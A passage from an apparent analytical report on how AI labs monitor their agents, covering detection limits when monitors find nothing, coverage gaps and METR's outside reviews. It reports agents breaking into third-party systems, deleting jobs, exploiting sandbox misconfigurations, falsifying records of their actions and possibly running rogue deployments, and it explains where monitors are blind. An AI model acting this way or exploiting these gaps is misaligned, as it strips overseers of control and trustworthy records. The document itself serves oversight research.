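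Developers can reduce reviewers' load by grouping flags from the same session, since one long session may produce dozens. This works well for false alarms with a common cause, but a reviewer may then dismiss a whole session based on a few flags.

### What finding nothing means

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported finding no scheming or sabotage in the internal use they monitored. How reassuring this is depends on how many cases the monitors would have found if there had been any.

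Suppose a developer's models make *N* exchanges, a monitor inspects a random share *c* of them, its recall is *r*, and the true rate of some kind of misbehaviour is *p*. The expected number of real cases that it flags is *Ncrp*. If the cases are rare and independent, the probability of flagging none is about e^(−*Ncrp*). This falls to 5% when *Ncrp* is about 3, so a developer that finds nothing can be 95% confident that the rate is below

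*p* ≈ 3 / (*Ncr*).

If a monitor with 80% recall checks 25% of 10 million exchanges and finds nothing, the upper limit is 1.5 cases per million. The 10 million exchanges could therefore still contain up to about 15 cases.

The limit on the number of cases is 3 / (*cr*), regardless of the amount of traffic. Monitoring ten times as many exchanges in the same way gives a much tighter limit on the rate, but 15 cases could still be hidden among them. A tighter limit on the rate is enough for a nuisance that matters only in proportion to its frequency, but it is less reassuring when one case could be a disaster.

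When monitors find nothing, the number of cases they could have missed depends heavily on coverage and recall. OpenAI's coverage of its internal coding traffic is so high that a recall of 80% would limit undetected cases to about four. At a recall of 5%, the limit would be about 60. At Anthropic's 0.2% sampling rate and 80% recall, it would be almost 1,900. For sandbagging, which monitors may hardly detect at all, the limit can be too high to be informative.

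If "finding nothing" means that no reviewer confirmed a case, the recall in the formula should cover the whole process, including the filters and the reviewers. It should also be the recall for the misbehaviour in question. A monitor's 96% recall on SHADE-Arena doesn't justify assuming 96% for a model that sincerely writes that its victims aren't real.

The formula also assumes that a monitor is equally likely to inspect a bad exchange and a harmless one. Suppose half of the 10 million exchanges come from standard agent software, where the monitor inspects 50%, and the other half from local set-ups, where it inspects none. Overall coverage is still 25%, and a developer that finds nothing will calculate the same limit of 15 cases. But the local set-ups could contain 1,000 cases, and the monitor would find none of them.

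A developer can avoid this error by calculating a separate limit for each kind of activity. In this example, the limit for the standard software is about 7.5 cases. There is no limit for the local set-ups, and the developer should report that instead of hiding it in an average.

Misbehaviour may well be concentrated where there is no monitoring, even if no model is trying to avoid it. Anthropic's offline monitoring did not cover the sub-agents that deleted computing jobs, and mostly did not cover third-party evaluations, where the break-ins occurred. In its August report, Anthropic is also less confident about customers' use than about its own. It rates catastrophic harm from internal use as "likely to be mitigated" when the damage is reversible and doesn't involve diffuse sandbagging, but considers mitigation only "somewhat likely" for external use.

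A search's failure to find serious cases is more credible if it finds minor ones. After the July incidents, Anthropic ran automated monitors over transcripts from its recent internal evaluations. In evaluations that used its own sandbox tooling, it found no model that had broken through the sandbox boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find that models had used various configuration errors, none of which had led to a compromise outside the sandbox. These findings show that the search could recognise at least some boundary problems.

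Outside reviewers also rely on the absence of major incidents. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low but not negligible risk of enabling a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. METR thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis, and said it was more confident because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

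The value of those weeks depends on how likely a dangerous model would have been to cause an incident that people noticed. Suppose METR had initially estimated a 2% probability that the model was dangerous. If a dangerous model had a 50% chance of causing a noticeable incident in that time, the absence of one should lower the estimate to about 1%. If that chance was only 10%, the estimate should fall only to 1.8%.

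At the time, an early version of Opus 4.6 had already broken into third parties' systems in the January test, though nobody discovered this until August. METR's statement was about public use of the released model, so the discovery did not make it wrong. But anyone counting known incidents in March would have missed this one.

### What outsiders have been able to check

METR has had the most access of any outside group whose work on these monitors is public. Its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, drew on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and on non-public information about how the companies used them. METR found that real monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. This evidence is especially useful for Google and Meta, because the published accounts of offline monitoring come from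 OpenAI and Anthropic.

METR also considered it plausible that agents inside these companies had both the ability and reasons to set up a small rogue deployment, meaning one that runs without anyone's knowledge or approval. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. That is reassuring only if someone investigates, and a monitor with low recall may miss the behavior that would prompt an investigation. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months.

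METR examined individual transcripts when it investigated OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw chains of thought, as well as more than 70,000 messages and files that some 1,200 agents had exchanged.

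People could not read all of this in the time available, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also depended on OpenAI to find the records. After METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a more comprehensive set, but a small fraction of the relevant activity was still missing. Judging the soundness of OpenAI's own investigation was outside METR's scope, and METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

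The investigation also raised a problem for any recall estimate that treats transcripts as accurate. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, an agent had successfully falsified part of the record of its actions, though always on a small scale. A developer that tests its monitors only on transcripts would not detect this, so it also needs to compare the transcripts with logs from the machines that ran the commands.

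Companies have had different rights over what METR can publish. Jurkovic and colleagues, who reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, say that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any of it, but removed nothing. The outcome was different for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which outsiders saw more sensitive evidence. That assessment examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, rather than monitoring.

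| METR's work in 2026 | Main evidence | What the company could remove | What it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation of OpenAI's agents, August | Transcripts, messages and visits to OpenAI | Non-public information, apart from the general scope and terms | Some quantities, and all but 30 direct excerpts of reasoning; nothing else important unless METR noted it |
| Review of Anthropic's risk report, October | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Anything, including the whole review | Nothing |
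| Assessment of AI's effect on Anthropic's research, November | Confidential information from inside Anthropic | Any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The review with no redactions was also the one for which METR had seen the least. Three cases can't establish a rule, but although deeper access gives the reviewer better evidence, readers will likely see less of it. A company has little to remove from a review that relies on the company's own report.

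Anthropic said it made the November redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason, and METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered. But METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second reader would be most useful for evidence like this, but outsiders have to accept or reject METR's interpretation without seeing the evidence.

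Redactions about monitoring are also justified because describing a blind spot could help a model exploit it. Most of what the Centre for the Governance of AI asks for would not create this problem. A company can publish the share of planted attacks that reach human review, the share that reviewers escalate and how long detection takes, without explaining which attacks got through. It would have to be more careful with coverage, because detailed figures for each kind of activity could show a model which activities are not monitored.

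A reviewer that depends on a company's cooperation may also soften its report. METR took no payment for the OpenAI investigation, but it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It says it was aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its substantive conclusions. Few reviewers admit to such pressure, and a law requiring access would reduce it.

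Readers of the companies' own reports have to make a larger assumption, that the companies are not silently leaving out the worst. On that assumption, thezvi found Anthropic's August report moderately encouraging despite the mistakes it disclosed. Outside investigators could test the assumption by choosing which records to examine instead of relying on the company's selection.

METR's investigation of Anthropic's four break-ins should come closer to this, because its agreement with the company gives it much wider access. METR does not appear to have published its results by early December 2026, so the only figures on how Anthropic's monitors would have handled those incidents come from Anthropic.
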